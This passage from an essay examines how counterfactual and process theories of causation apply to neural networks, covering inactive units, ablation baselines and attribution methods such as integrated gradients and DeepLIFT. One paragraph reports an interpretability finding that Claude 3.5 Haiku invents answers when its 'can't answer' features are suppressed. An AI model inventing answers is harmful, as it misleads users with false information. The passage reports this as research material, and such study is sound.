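None of these definitions is easy to apply to a large network. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single variable is a cause under the modified definition is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Lee and Bareinboim tested their algorithm on random models with up to 20 variables. It typically took less than a second when each variable depended directly on at most three others, but its advantage over the older definitions shrank as that number grew. A unit in a neural network often has thousands of direct inputs.

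### A gradient of 1 and a change with no effect

Gradients can also mislead in the other direction. The function f(x) = |x| has a slope of 1 at x = 1, but replacing 1 by −1 leaves the output at 1. A network can compute this function with two hidden units:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

At x = 1, the first unit carries the signal and the second is inactive. At x = −1, they swap roles. If x could only be 1 or −1, the network would be a switch. The sign of x would determine which unit carries the signal, but the output would be the same either way.

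The gradient of 1 shows that x is not idle on this input, since raising x from 1 to 1.1 raises the output to 1.1. It doesn't show that any particular finite change will have an effect. Changing x from 1 to −1 leaves the output unchanged, although extending the slope would predict a fall of 2. Replacing x with 0 lowers the output by 1.

Preemption can produce the same mismatch when signals are continuous. Take

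y = s + ReLU(1 − 2s),

where the ReLU unit is a backup. At s = 1 the backup's pre-activation is −1, so it is inactive, and both the output and its slope are 1. Ablating s to zero raises the backup's activation to 1, and the output is 1 again. Halfway, at s = 0.5, the backup is still inactive and the output is only 0.5. Here the gradient reveals a dependence that ablation misses. Freezing the backup at zero while ablating s also reveals it, because the output then falls to 0.

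### Two sceptical replies

A sceptic can accept all of this about the eleven inputs and still say that something that makes no difference is not a cause. This position is coherent, and preemption does not automatically refute it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Northcott argued in 2021 that even preemption does not undermine identifying causation with counterfactual dependence. The view also has practical appeal, because someone who asks what would happen if x₁ alone were turned off gets the right answer, "nothing", without choosing between rival definitions or deciding which intermediate variables to include.

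On this view, though, x₁ can become a cause without any change to x₁ or its connection to the unit. If x₂ to x₆ are turned off, the output depends on each of the six inputs that remain. The sceptic can reply that making a difference always depends on the circumstances, just as fuel makes no difference in a car with a dead battery. But then "x₁ is idle" means only that x₁ makes no difference while at least six of the others are on. An engineer who finds that each of the eleven inputs is idle in this sense can safely remove any one of them, but still doesn't know whether it is safe to remove six.

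Others would say that only the group caused the unit to fire. The modified Halpern-Pearl definition makes this precise, but it doesn't single out one group. Turning off any six of the eleven inputs would have stopped the unit, so each of the 462 sets of six counts equally as a cause, and the full set of eleven is larger than necessary. Someone who prefers to name all eleven as the cause has to explain why x₁₂ isn't included too. The obvious explanation is that x₁₂ belongs to none of the sets of six, while x₁ belongs to 252 of them, but anyone who gives it has already accepted a causal difference between x₁ and an input that does nothing.

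## Whether an inactive unit can be a cause

A unit's inactivity may matter if the unit would have blocked the output by firing. An inactive unit does look idle in a more literal sense than the eleven inputs to the overdetermined unit, which were all on, because it adds zero to the pre-activation of every unit it feeds.

Take a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output:

h = ReLU(x − 1), y = ReLU(1 − 2h).

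The hidden unit works as a veto. At x = 0 its pre-activation is −1, so h is 0 and y is 1. At x = 2, h is 1, the output's pre-activation is 1 − 2 = −1, and y is 0.

| Test | At x = 0 | At x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output's sensitivity to the input, dy/dx | 0 | 0 |
| Output's sensitivity to the unit, dy/dh | −2 | 0 |
| Gradient times activation, h × dy/dh | 0 | 0 |
| Change in y after ablating h to zero | 0 | +1 |
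| Change in y after patching in h from the other input | −1 | +1 |

At x = 0, the input gradient, gradient times activation and zero-ablation all fail to detect the veto. Gradient times activation and zero-ablation would give zero for any inactive unit in any network, however strongly the output depended on it, because the first multiplies by an activation of zero and the second replaces a zero with a zero. Their agreement doesn't confirm that the unit is idle, because gradient times activation is a linear estimate of what zero-ablation measures, which is how much the output would fall if the activation were set to zero.

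The input gradient is zero for a different reason. The only path from x to y runs through h, an inactive ReLU. If the network also had a direct connection from x to y, so that y = ReLU(1 − 2h) + 3x, the input gradient at x = 0 would be 3, although h would still be inactive.

The derivative dy/dh reveals the veto at x = 0 but overstates its effect. At a constant slope, raising h to 1 would lower the output by 2, but the output falls by only 1, because it stops at 0. At x = 2, the output's own ReLU is inactive, so dy/dh is zero even though ablating h to zero restores the output. The same ablation does not reveal the veto at x = 0.

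### Does the unit's inactivity cause the output?

On a counterfactual account, an inactive unit can be a cause. If h had been 1 at x = 0, y would have been 0. No other variable has to change first, so the inactive unit has a degree of responsibility of 1 by Chockler and Halpern's measure, compared with 1/6 for each of the eleven active inputs. A structural causal model treats 0 as a value like any other. Lewis's original theory related only events, and an absence is not an event. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later extended the theory to absences, so a gardener's failure to water the plants could cause their death.

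Process theories imply the opposite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Processes* compares Wesley Salmon's version with Phil Dowe's. In both, a causal process is the history of an object with a conserved quantity, such as energy, momentum or charge, and a causal interaction is an exchange of such a quantity. Salmon also requires the process to transmit a nonzero amount of the quantity at every moment. In *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects*, Dowe gives the example of not throwing a rock through a window across the road. No process connects the missing throw to the intact window, so the missing throw isn't a cause.

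It is unclear how to apply this theory to a network. Taken literally, it describes the computer running the network. A processor stores 0 as a definite physical state, multiplies it by −2 and adds the result to 1, so physical processes do connect the inactive unit to the output. But the processor does the same for a unit whose outgoing weight is zero, which can't affect the output. Woodward raised a general version of this problem. Physical processes connect the chalking of a white billiard ball to the black ball's later sinking, yet the chalk mark doesn't cause the black ball to sink. Dowe has proposed a further condition to exclude such irrelevant connections.

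A more natural translation says that one unit transmits something to another only when it sends a nonzero signal. On this reading, when x = 0, the output unit's bias of 1 produces the output, and the hidden unit does not because it sends 0.

Dowe nevertheless gives absences a role, which he calls quasi-causation. The absence of A quasi-caused B if B occurred, A did not, and there was some C such that:

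- C caused B, and
- if A had occurred, it would have prevented B by interacting with C.

The output unit's bias (C) turned the output on (B), and the firing of h (A) would have cancelled the bias if its signal had been strong enough, so h's inactivity is a quasi-cause of y = 1.

According to Dowe, quasi-causes serve as means, evidence and explanations much as causes do, and the distinction matters only in metaphysics. An engineer who asks whether the veto unit matters at x = 0 should therefore get the same answer from Dowe as from Lewis. Jonathan Schaffer objects that if quasi-causation plays all these roles, it deserves the name "causation" more than what Dowe calls causation does. He also objects that the definition of quasi-causation relies on what would cause what in other possible worlds, where our conservation laws may fail. This is less of a problem for a network, because its equations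 determine what would have happened if h had fired.

### A unit that suppresses a suppressor

Suppose another unit, g, can switch off a suppressor, s:

g = ReLU(a), s = ReLU(1 − 2g), y = ReLU(1 − 2s).

When a is 0, g is 0, s is 1 and y is 0. When a is 1, g is 1, s is 0 and y is 1. In the second case, the output y is on because g turns off s, which would otherwise keep y off. Philosophers call this double prevention. The only unit between g and y is s, which is inactive, so no nonzero signal passes from g to y.

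At a = 1, g is firing, but dy/dg is zero because s is inactive. Ablating g still turns s on and the output off. The gradient dy/ds is −2, but ablating s to zero changes nothing. An experimenter who used only one of these tests and discarded the unit that scored zero would lose half of the mechanism.

In *Causation by Disconnection*, Schaffer argues that some causes have no physical connection to their effects. One example is a gun in which a catch called the sear holds back a spring. Pulling the trigger moves the sear, and the spring uncoils and drives the striker into the cartridge. Pulling the trigger only removes an obstacle, so a process theory seems to imply that it does not cause the shot.

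Dowe accepts a similar conclusion about drowning. Holding someone's head under water kills by preventing oxygen from reaching them, so Dowe classes it as quasi-causation rather than causation. Dowe explains the strong intuition that it is causation by saying that we can seldom tell the two apart, and so don't have separate intuitions about them. This protects the theory from the counterexample, but it also means that an act can kill someone without being a cause of their death in Dowe's sense.

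Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* uses double prevention to challenge the thesis that dependence between entirely distinct events is enough for causation. Hall knows of no counterfactual theorist who rejects that thesis. If we separate dependence from production, as Hall does, the output depends on g but is produced by the output unit's bias.

Intuitions are weaker in other cases of double prevention. Suppose an engine fault grounds a fighter plane that would have intercepted a bomber, and the bomber destroys its target. It sounds odd to say that the fault caused the destruction. One difference from the gun is that the sear is already holding the spring when the trigger moves the sear, whereas the fighter never begins to stop the bomber. A feedforward network is more like the fighter case, because it computes s only once, with g's signal already included. Someone who thinks this difference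 matters could call the trigger a cause and deny that g is one, but would still have to predict that ablating g turns the output off.

### Too many absences

If absences can be causes, there may be far too many causes. Baltimore (2011) observes that common sense might blame the gardener for a plant's death but would not blame everyone else who failed to water it. Their omissions seem more like background conditions. In Dowe's example, a person "caused" the death of some penguins by failing to fly to the Antarctic and stop a shark attack.

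The problem is worse in language models. Researchers often describe a model's internal state in terms of features, which a separate network learns to extract from the activations so that only a few are active at a time. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (Swain and Dutta, 2026) reports that roughly 99% of the features are inactive on any given prompt, or about 990,000 in a set of a million. Many of these would change the output if an experimenter raised them far enough, and a list of causes that included them all would explain very little.

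One reply is to count only departures from a default as causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* traces this idea to Hart and Honoré's work on causation in the law. A gardener normally waters the plants and a stranger doesn't, so only the gardener's failure to water them is a departure. Gallow, in *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, similarly defines production as an uninterrupted process that propagates "non-inertial" states. If zero is the default or inertial state of every ReLU unit, this reply rules out the 990,000 unwanted causes, but it also rules out the veto unit.

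A default based on what usually happens would count fewer inactive units as causes. If the veto unit fires on 99 inputs out of 100, its inactivity on the remaining one is a good explanation of the output. If a unit fires on only one input in a million, its inactivity on the others is more like the stranger's and explains little. These results seem sensible, but they depend on which inputs the dataset contains. A default based on duty, such as the gardener's job, has no clear counterpart in a network.

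In *The Absent Relata Problem*, Botterill and Lavelle reject the accounts of Beebee, Dowe and Schaffer. They start from contrastive explanation, combined with an investigation of how the effect actually came about. For example, the veto network outputs 1 at x = 0 but 0 at x = 2 because h is 0 at the first input and 1 at the second. A unit that is inactive on both inputs can't explain this difference.

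Interpretability researchers already treat inactive units as possible causes when they compare a "clean" input with a corrupted version of it. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), features receive a nonzero score only if their activations differ between the two inputs. About 10,700 to 31,100 features per example met this condition. A feature that is inactive on the clean input can meet it if the corrupted input activates the feature.

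The choice of prompt pair limits what activation patching can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the example of replacing Angela Merkel with Joe Biden in a prompt. Patching finds components that distinguish the two people but misses components that respond to political leaders in general. It would also miss a unit that can block an output but stays inactive for both names.

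### What should replace a zero?

Zero may look like a natural default for a ReLU unit, but *How to use and interpret activation patching* denies that a zero activation has any special meaning and considers the dataset average slightly more principled. Suppose the veto unit has an activation of 0 on 90% of a dataset and 1 on the other 10%. At x = 0, where the output is normally 1, the usual replacements give these results:

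| Replacement for h | Value | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1 |
| Most common value | 0 | 1 |
| Mean | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Value from a random input | 0 or 1 | 1 or 0, averaging 0.9 |
| Value from x = 2 | 1 | 0 |

*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) proposes replacing a unit's activation with its most common value, because activations often cluster around a single peak. The replacement is then typical of the unit, but for a ReLU unit that is usually inactive, that value is zero, so the method is the same as zero-ablation. Replacing the activation with its mean does reveal the veto, but the mean is 0.1, an activation the unit never has in this dataset. Random replacement uses only activations that occur in the dataset, but a small sample might contain no input on which the unit fires.

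The appropriate replacement value depends on the contrast being tested, and the network's equations don't determine which contrast to use. Replacing an inactive unit's 0 with the activation from x = 2 tests whether it matters that the unit is inactive rather than firing at that strength. Replacing it with 0 tests nothing, because the activation is already 0. When the unit fires, replacing its activation with 0 tests whether the firing matters.

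The choice of replacement value can change a study's conclusions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) examines circuits, which are sets of components that can perform a task while the experimenter ablates the rest of the model. It tests whether a circuit found on one band of inputs works better on that band than on others. With replacements sampled from other inputs, circuits had a small but statistically significant advantage on their own band in every model. With mean replacements, the advantage was not significant in any model, and with zeros it reversed in two. The study concludes that the advantage came from the sampled activations rather than from specialisation.

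### Inactive features in attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows which features influenced one another on a particular prompt. Its nodes are the active features, and each edge gives the direct contribution of one feature to another's input. An inactive feature contributes nothing and so doesn't appear. Swain and Dutta point out that the Anthropic researchers who developed the method in 2025 acknowledged this as a limitation, because a feature's inactivity may be essential to the model's response.

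Those researchers had found such a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that represent known people or familiar questions suppress features that lead the model to say it can't answer. Explaining why the model invents an answer requires knowing what kept the "can't answer" features inactive, but the graph omits these inactive features by default. A researcher who already suspects a particular feature can add it by hand. To find others, the team compared pairs of prompts, one about a known person and one about an unknown person. The team also suggested looking for features that a single ablation would activate.

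Swain and Dutta distinguish inactive features that the input doesn't drive from those that it drives but that active features suppress, holding them below their threshold. Suppose two features each have a pre-activation of −1. The first receives no signals and has a bias of −1. The second receives +3 from the input and −4 from active features. Both have an activation of 0, which small changes in their inputs don't alter. Removing the negative signals leaves the first at 0 and raises the second to 3. Experiments on five language models revealed suppressed features that help determine whether a model refuses harmful requests.

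Counting only the features that something actively prevented from firing shortens the list of absences considerably, but it leaves out cases like the veto unit at x = 0, which is inactive because its input is too low. The output depends on that unit's inactivity just as much as it would if another unit had suppressed it. A search for suppressed features can therefore find some important absences, but it can't show that the remaining inactive features are irrelevant.

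*DifFRACT* (2026) builds attribution graphs for image-generating diffusion models and uses negative edges to find features that suppress a competing concept. It reports that switching an image from one concept to another requires intervening on both the features of the current concept and the features that suppress the alternative. Choosing features by how active they are on a concept finds only the first group.

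### Evidence from image classifiers

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, address the same problem by looking at the unit that fires. They say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding that concept to the input would lower the neuron's activation. By this definition, the output unit in the veto network encodes the absence of whatever activates h.

Standard attribution methods have difficulty with such neurons because an absent concept has no pixels to highlight. Hesse and colleagues trained a small network to tell images with a green pixel from images without one. For an image without one, integrated gradients highlighted the other coloured pixels, which supported the "no green" score, but did not show that green mattered. When the researchers calculated attributions for the same score on images with a green pixel, that pixel received a negative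 attribution.

They also tested large image classifiers. For each channel in the last layer before the classification, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner. In VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch, and 0.94 with a patch chosen because it activated that channel least. In ResNet-50, the averages were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03. Random patches lowered the activation much less, so it is unlikely that the drop came merely from pasting something odd into the image.

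An attempt to remove a model's bias can fail if it ignores the effect of absent features. Hesse and colleagues added a colourful patch to every benign image in a set of skin lesion photographs and trained a model while penalising it for using the patch as evidence that a lesion was benign. The model still treated a missing patch as evidence of malignancy. When the researchers put patches on malignant images instead, it classified only 17% of them correctly. When they also penalised the patch's negative attribution to the "malignant" score during training, that figure rose to 43%. Average accuracy on images without patches rose from 77% to 81%, the same as for a model trained without the bias.

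### Units that are off without being at zero

Many current language models use GELU or SiLU instead of ReLU. *TeLU Activation Function for Fast and Stable Deep Learning* (2024) defines SiLU as z × sigmoid(z), where z is the pre-activation. Both GELU and SiLU approach zero as z becomes very negative, but a moderately negative z gives a small negative activation and usually a nonzero slope.

If the veto unit used SiLU, its activation at x = 0 would be −0.269 rather than 0. The output would be 1 + 2 × 0.269 = 1.538, and ablating the unit to zero would lower it to 1. Gradient times activation would be 0.538, and the input gradient would be −0.145. All three tests gave zero for the ReLU veto but would give nonzero results here. With a pre-activation of −10, the activation would be only −0.00045, and these effects would be easy to mistake for zero.

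Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, tested whether language models use this negative range. They selected neurons whose pre-activations were far from normally distributed, then raised the negative pre-activations to zero and left the positive ones unchanged. In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, doing this to 2% of the neurons in each affected layer doubled perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text.

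Changing just 1% also sharply reduced the models' ability to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. To raise perplexity by the same amount using the neurons whose distributions were closest to normal, Kong and colleagues had to change about half of them in Mistral, and this harmed grammatical judgment much less. In Llama, the larger intervention raised the error rate on general question answering by about 11 percentage points, compared with 4 for the smaller one. The damage therefore depended on which neurons lost their negative values, as well as on how much worse the model became overall.

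Many models also multiply the SiLU or GELU value, called the gate, by a second signal. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, explain that a weakly negative gate reverses the sign of the neuron's output. If the second signal is 3, a gate pre-activation of 1 gives an activation of 2.19, while −1 gives −0.81. In the negative case, the neuron subtracts from later layers some of what it would add if its gate were open. The activation can also be exactly zero with the gate open, if the second signal is zero. A small change to the second signal would then change the activation, even though the activation is zero, as it is for a ReLU unit far below its threshold.

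## Attribution methods that compare an input with a baseline

Ablation to zero and the input gradient both missed the inactive veto unit, but replacing its activation with the one from another input revealed it. Several attribution methods also compare two values of a variable. They score the variable by what happens between a reference value, called the baseline, and its actual value, so a flat region around the actual value does not force the score to zero. This solves the problem in the one-ReLU example, but each method can still give a score of zero to a variable that matters.

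### The sensitivity axiom

Sundararajan and colleagues define an axiom, *sensitivity*, that gradients violate. A method satisfies it if, whenever an input and a baseline differ in exactly one feature and the network's output differs between them, the method gives that feature a nonzero score. For example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) outputs 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 2, so x must receive a nonzero score, but the gradient at x = 2 is zero.

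The name "sensitivity" is confusing because a derivative measures sensitivity in the ordinary sense, while the axiom concerns a finite change from the baseline to the input. Multiplying the gradient by the input does not satisfy the axiom either, since an input of 2 times a gradient of 0 is still 0. Guided backpropagation and deconvolutional networks, two other early ways of drawing saliency maps, also fail it because they pass a signal back through a ReLU only if the ReLU is active on the input.

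The axiom does not apply when several features differ from the baseline. If eleven inputs are on and the baseline has them all off, a method could give ten of them a score of zero without violating it.

### Integrated gradients and completeness

Integrated gradients follows the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. A number α between 0 and 1 marks the position on the line, and the score of feature i is

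IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

Integrated gradients scores a feature by multiplying its distance from its baseline value by the average derivative of the output with respect to that feature, taken along the straight line from the baseline to the input. In the one-ReLU network, the line runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is 1/2 and the score is 2 × 1/2 = 1.

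The scores of all the features add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Let g(α) be the network's output at position α. By the chain rule, g′(α) is the sum, over the features, of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times the output's derivative with respect to feature i at that position. Integrating g′ from 0 to 1 gives F(x) − F(x′), and integrating the sum term by term gives the scores. Completeness implies sensitivity, because if only one feature differs from the baseline, every other feature scores zero and that feature's score is F(x) − F(x′).

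Completeness also prevents a method from giving every overdetermining cause a score of zero. For example, the output of the smooth eleven-input unit, σ(total − 5.5), rises from 0.004 at the baseline, where all inputs are off, to 0.996 when all are on. Because the inputs play identical roles, each receives about 0.09, even though turning off one input alone lowers the output by only 0.007. The method fails on the hard threshold unit, whose output jumps from 0 to 1. The gradient is zero on both sides of the jump, so every score is zero. The proof of completeness doesn't cover this unit because it requires a continuous function.

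In practice a computer replaces the integral with a sum, typically over 20 to 300 points. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) recommends using completeness to check the result. If the scores don't add up to the difference in output, the sum needs more points.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, which Avanti Shrikumar and colleagues proposed in 2016, needs no path. It runs the network on the input and on the baseline, then works backwards through the network once, as backpropagation does. Where backpropagation would use the slope of an activation function, DeepLIFT's rescale rule uses a ratio of finite differences,

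m = (h − h′) / (z − z′),

where z and h are the unit's pre-activation and activation on the input, and z′ and h′ are their values on the baseline. Weighted sums keep their ordinary weights. Multiplying these factors along each path and adding up the paths gives a multiplier for every input, and the input's score is its multiplier times xᵢ − x′ᵢ.

Between x = 0 and x = 2, the pre-activation in the one-ReLU network falls from 1 to −1 and the activation falls from 1 to 0. The ratio of the change in activation to the change in pre-activation is (0 − 1) / (−1 − 1) = 1/2. The weights before and after the unit are both −1, so the multiplier is (−1) × 1/2 × (−1) = 1/2. Multiplying this by the change in input again gives a score of 2 × 1/2 = 1.

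Sundararajan and colleagues object that such scores can depend on how a network calculates its function. The formulas

ReLU(ReLU(a) − 1 − ReLU(b)) and ReLU(ReLU(a − 1) − ReLU(b))

give the same output for every a and b. From the baseline (0, 0) to the input (3, 1), that output rises from 0 to 1. The rescale rule gives a and b scores of 1.5 and −0.5 with the first formula, but 2 and −1 with the second. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 with both, because derivatives depend only on the function. Sundararajan and colleagues make this *implementation invariance* a second axiom. It suits someone who wants to know how the output depends on the inputs. Someone who wants to know how the network produces the output has less reason to accept it, since some definitions of actual causation also give different verdicts on two networks that compute the same function.

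### Conductance

Dhamdhere and colleagues extend integrated gradients to hidden units. The conductance of a unit h is the part of the inputs' scores that passes through it:

Cond(h) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h) × (∂h/∂xᵢ) dα,

with both derivatives taken at the point x′ + α(x − x′). The conductances of all the units in a layer add up to F(x) − F(x′). For the unit h = 2x whose value the network caps at 1, gradient times activation is zero at x = 1, while the conductance from a baseline of 0 is 1.

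Conductance can also be nonzero for an inactive unit. In f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the hidden unit's activation is zero at x = 2, so ablating it to zero changes nothing. With a baseline of 0, its conductance is still 1, because its activation falls from 1 to 0 between the baseline and the input. With a baseline of 1.5, where the unit is already inactive, its conductance is zero.

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared several measures with ablation of filters in GoogLeNet. A filter is a group of units that detect the same pattern in different places. For each of 100 photographs, they ablated a measure's ten top-ranked filters one at a time and recorded how far the class score fell. The fall had a correlation of 0.79 with conductance, 0.07 with activation alone, and 0.92 with gradient times activation. They point out that ablating filters one at a time favours gradient times activation, which is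 a linear estimate of each ablation's effect. The 0.92 correlation is also only weak evidence that false zeros are rare, because a filter whose gradient was misleadingly close to zero would not have been in that measure's top ten.

A unit can have zero conductance without being idle. In the earlier network with output (h − g)², where h and g are equal on every input, the derivative with respect to h is zero everywhere on the line between any two inputs. The conductance of h is therefore zero for every input and baseline, though ablating h can change the output. Conductance is computed from many inputs, but at each one the unit has only the value that input gives it.

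### Averaging over the other inputs

Chattopadhyay and colleagues object that integrated gradients lets one feature's score depend on the values of the others. In their example, the output is y = ab and the baseline is (2, 2). For the input (3, 5), a receives a score of about 3.5 and b about 7.5. For the input (3, 100), a receives about 51 and b about 245. They call this result misleading because the score for a changes even though its value and baseline stay the same.

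A defender can reply that the effect of a depends on b. Raising a from 2 to 3 adds 2 to the output when b is 2, 5 when b is 5, and 100 when b is 100. The score of 3.5 is the average of 2 and 5, and 51 is the average of 2 and 100. An account of this output that ignored b's value would be wrong about the effect of changing a.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues want a score for a = 3 that doesn't depend on the rest of the input. Their average causal effect sets a feature to a value v, averages the output over the other features, and subtracts a baseline:

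ACE(xᵢ = v) = E[y | do(xᵢ = v)] − average over u of E[y | do(xᵢ = u)],

where u ranges evenly over the feature's possible values. If a ranges from 0 to 4 and b averages 2, the effect of a = 3 in the product is 3 × 2 − 2 × 2 = 2, whatever b is on this input. In the one-ReLU network, there are no other inputs to average over. With x ranging from 0 to 2, the average output is 0.75, so the effect of x = 2 is 0.25.

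Chattopadhyay and colleagues approximate the average from the output and its second derivatives at the mean of the other inputs, to avoid running the network on the whole dataset for every value. In a ReLU network the second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, so the approximation reduces to the output at that mean.

Averaging can also produce a zero for an input that affects the output. If b takes positive and negative values that average 0, every value of a has an average causal effect of 0, even though changing a changes the product whenever b isn't 0. A zero at a single value of a is even weaker evidence that a is idle. In the earlier example, a = 2 gets 0 only because it is the average value of a.

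Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on sequences whose class depends only on the first three numbers. Integrated gradients gave all three a positive score, while the average causal effect of the third was zero. They then replaced one of the three at a time with random noise in a million test sequences. The predicted class changed in 1,956 sequences for the first number, 9 for the second and none for the third. They concluded that the network did not use the third number and that integrated gradients was wrong. But integrated gradients gives zero to any variable on which the function does not depend, so unless the score was a numerical error, the third number affected the output somewhere between the baseline and the input. That effect may never have changed the predicted class, and the noise, which was centred on zero, may have been too small to reveal it.

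### Early evidence from image classifiers and LSTMs

In 2016, Sundararajan and colleagues made the first large-scale case for integrating gradients, using GoogLeNet. They found that the network's output levelled off as they brightened photographs from black. In a photograph of a camera, the pixels with the largest gradients lay on the camera at low brightness, and the region above the camera gained importance only as the output flattened. They then used 150 photographs to compare ranking pixels by gradients with ranking them by integrated gradients, blacking out the top 5,000 pixels (a tenth of the image) in steps of 100. The class score fell further with the ranking from integrated gradients. They warned that blacked-out images look unnatural, so the score can fall because the network was not trained on images like them.

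In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) set all the weights of four LSTMs by hand to avoid having to guess what a network relies on. An LSTM is a network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a memory. One of the four decides whether a string contains *a* followed by *b*, *b* by *c*, *c* by *d*, or *d* by *c*, with other letters allowed in between. It counts letters in its memory in steps of tanh(*u*), and raising the weight *u* pushes the tanh further into its flat part.

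For the string "accb", gradient times input gave every letter a score of zero once u reached 8. The network's score for the correct answer was 0.762, almost unchanged from 0.761 at u = 4. Integrated gradients still gave nonzero scores at u = 64, but its heatmaps for u = 8, 16 and 64 looked different, even though the three networks are nearly identical functions.

Another of Hao's networks reads a string of brackets and predicts which closing bracket comes next. Every gradient method, including integrated gradients, produced blank heatmaps for this network, which Hao attributes to extreme saturation. If the network's score differed between the actual string and the all-zero baseline, exact integrated gradients could not all be zero, so the numerical approximation must have missed the change. This happens easily when the output rises within a very short stretch of the line from baseline to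 input. For example, the function σ(10000(x − 0.503)) goes from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, but its slope is practically zero at every point in a sum over 100 evenly spaced points. The completeness check exposes the error, because the attributions add up to practically 0 instead of 1.

Hao built a second network for the string task that gives the same classifications but works as an automaton, moving between a fixed set of states as it reads each letter. In 100 random strings, Hao repeatedly removed the letter with the highest score until none of the four patterns remained. With a good attribution method, this takes few removals.

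| Order of removal | Counting network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Setting one letter at a time to zero | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Random | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Best possible | 42.7% | 42.7% |

Integrated gradients came close to the best possible result on the counting network but did little better than chance on the automaton. Occlusion, which sets letters to zero one at a time, did much better on the automaton. On the counting network, however, it gave both a's in the string "aacb" a score of zero because either one is enough to complete the pattern, which is a known weakness of the method.

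### What the baseline hides

Integrated gradients always gives zero to a feature that equals its baseline value, because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. With a black image as the baseline, the black parts of a killer whale get no credit. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient whose reading is 0. With an all-zero baseline, blood sugar gets a score of zero, although that reading would be fatal.

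A variable can get a score of 0 even when its gradient is far from zero. Sarpong and Commey take the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1). A baseline of (0, 0) gives each variable a score of 1/2, but a baseline of (1, 0) gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 1. Yet the derivative with respect to x₁ is 1, and setting x₁ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

Researchers have tried many baselines for images, including blurred copies, random noise and the image furthest from the original. The choice affects the method's performance. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) scored pixel rankings for 500 photographs on how well they identify what the classifier uses. Integrated gradients scored 0.156 with a black image, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy. A variant that adds coarse structure before fine detail, instead of following the straight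 line from baseline to image, stayed between 0.314 and 0.345.

Another method, expected gradients, averages the scores over many baselines drawn from the data. A feature then automatically gets a zero only if it equals its baseline value in every sample. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* acknowledges that someone still has to choose the baseline distribution. *FRInGe* (2026) describes baseline choice as a recurring practical problem because different baselines can yield qualitatively different explanations.

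Defenders reply that a score should depend on the baseline, because the baseline is part of the question. Sarpong and Commey, whose survey appeared in July 2026, count this dependence as a failure only if researchers leave their baseline unstated or present the result as the only correct attribution. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) likewise treats an explicit baseline as a possible advantage, but warns that an average state that never occurs may be a poor baseline. Contrastive accounts of causation similarly hold that whether x = 2 matters depends on the alternative value it is compared with.

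The reply is convincing where there is a natural alternative. *WOMBAT* (2026), which tests attribution methods on 14 networks with known workings, justifies an all-zero baseline on the grounds that, given this input, each network's output indicates that its pattern is absent. But an input can produce a neutral output even if some of its feature values aren't neutral. For example, an all-zero patient record might receive an average risk score even though a blood sugar of zero is fatal.

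### What the path hides

Even with a fixed baseline, the scores depend on the path taken from the baseline to the input, because different paths can divide the same total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight line between them, x₁ is the smaller value, so integrated gradients assigns the entire increase of 1 to x₁ and zero to x₂. But setting x₂ to its baseline value of 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. The sensitivity axiom doesn't rule out this false zero, because it applies only when the input and the baseline differ in one feature, and here they differ in two.

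The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, gives both features credit here. It switches the features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time and averages over all possible orders. Whichever feature switches second raises the minimum from 0 to 1, so each receives 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one of the two methods' answers is "somewhat subjective". They also note that the number of orders is enormous for an image, and that the mixtures of baseline and input may be unlike anything the network saw in training.

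They argue for the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two features with interchangeable roles and equal values. Sarpong and Commey accept that several sets of axioms lead to the same method, but add that each set fixes in advance what kind of method is allowed. *IG2* (2024) replaces the straight line with a path constructed from gradients, and constructs the baseline from gradients too. It gives an example with a maximum function in which the smaller input gets a score of zero on the straight line but a nonzero score under the new method.

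### Gradients from the flat part of the path

Integrated gradients can draw heavily on the part of the path where the output changes little, although it was supposed to draw mainly on the part where the output changes. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) tested this on 2,500 photographs and three image classifiers in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*. They split each path at the point where the class score had completed 90% of its rise. In the classifier Inception-v3, that point came 28% of the way along the path on average. By completeness, the attributions from the rest of the path add up to only 10% of the total, but their overall size was about 2.5 times that of the attributions from the first part.

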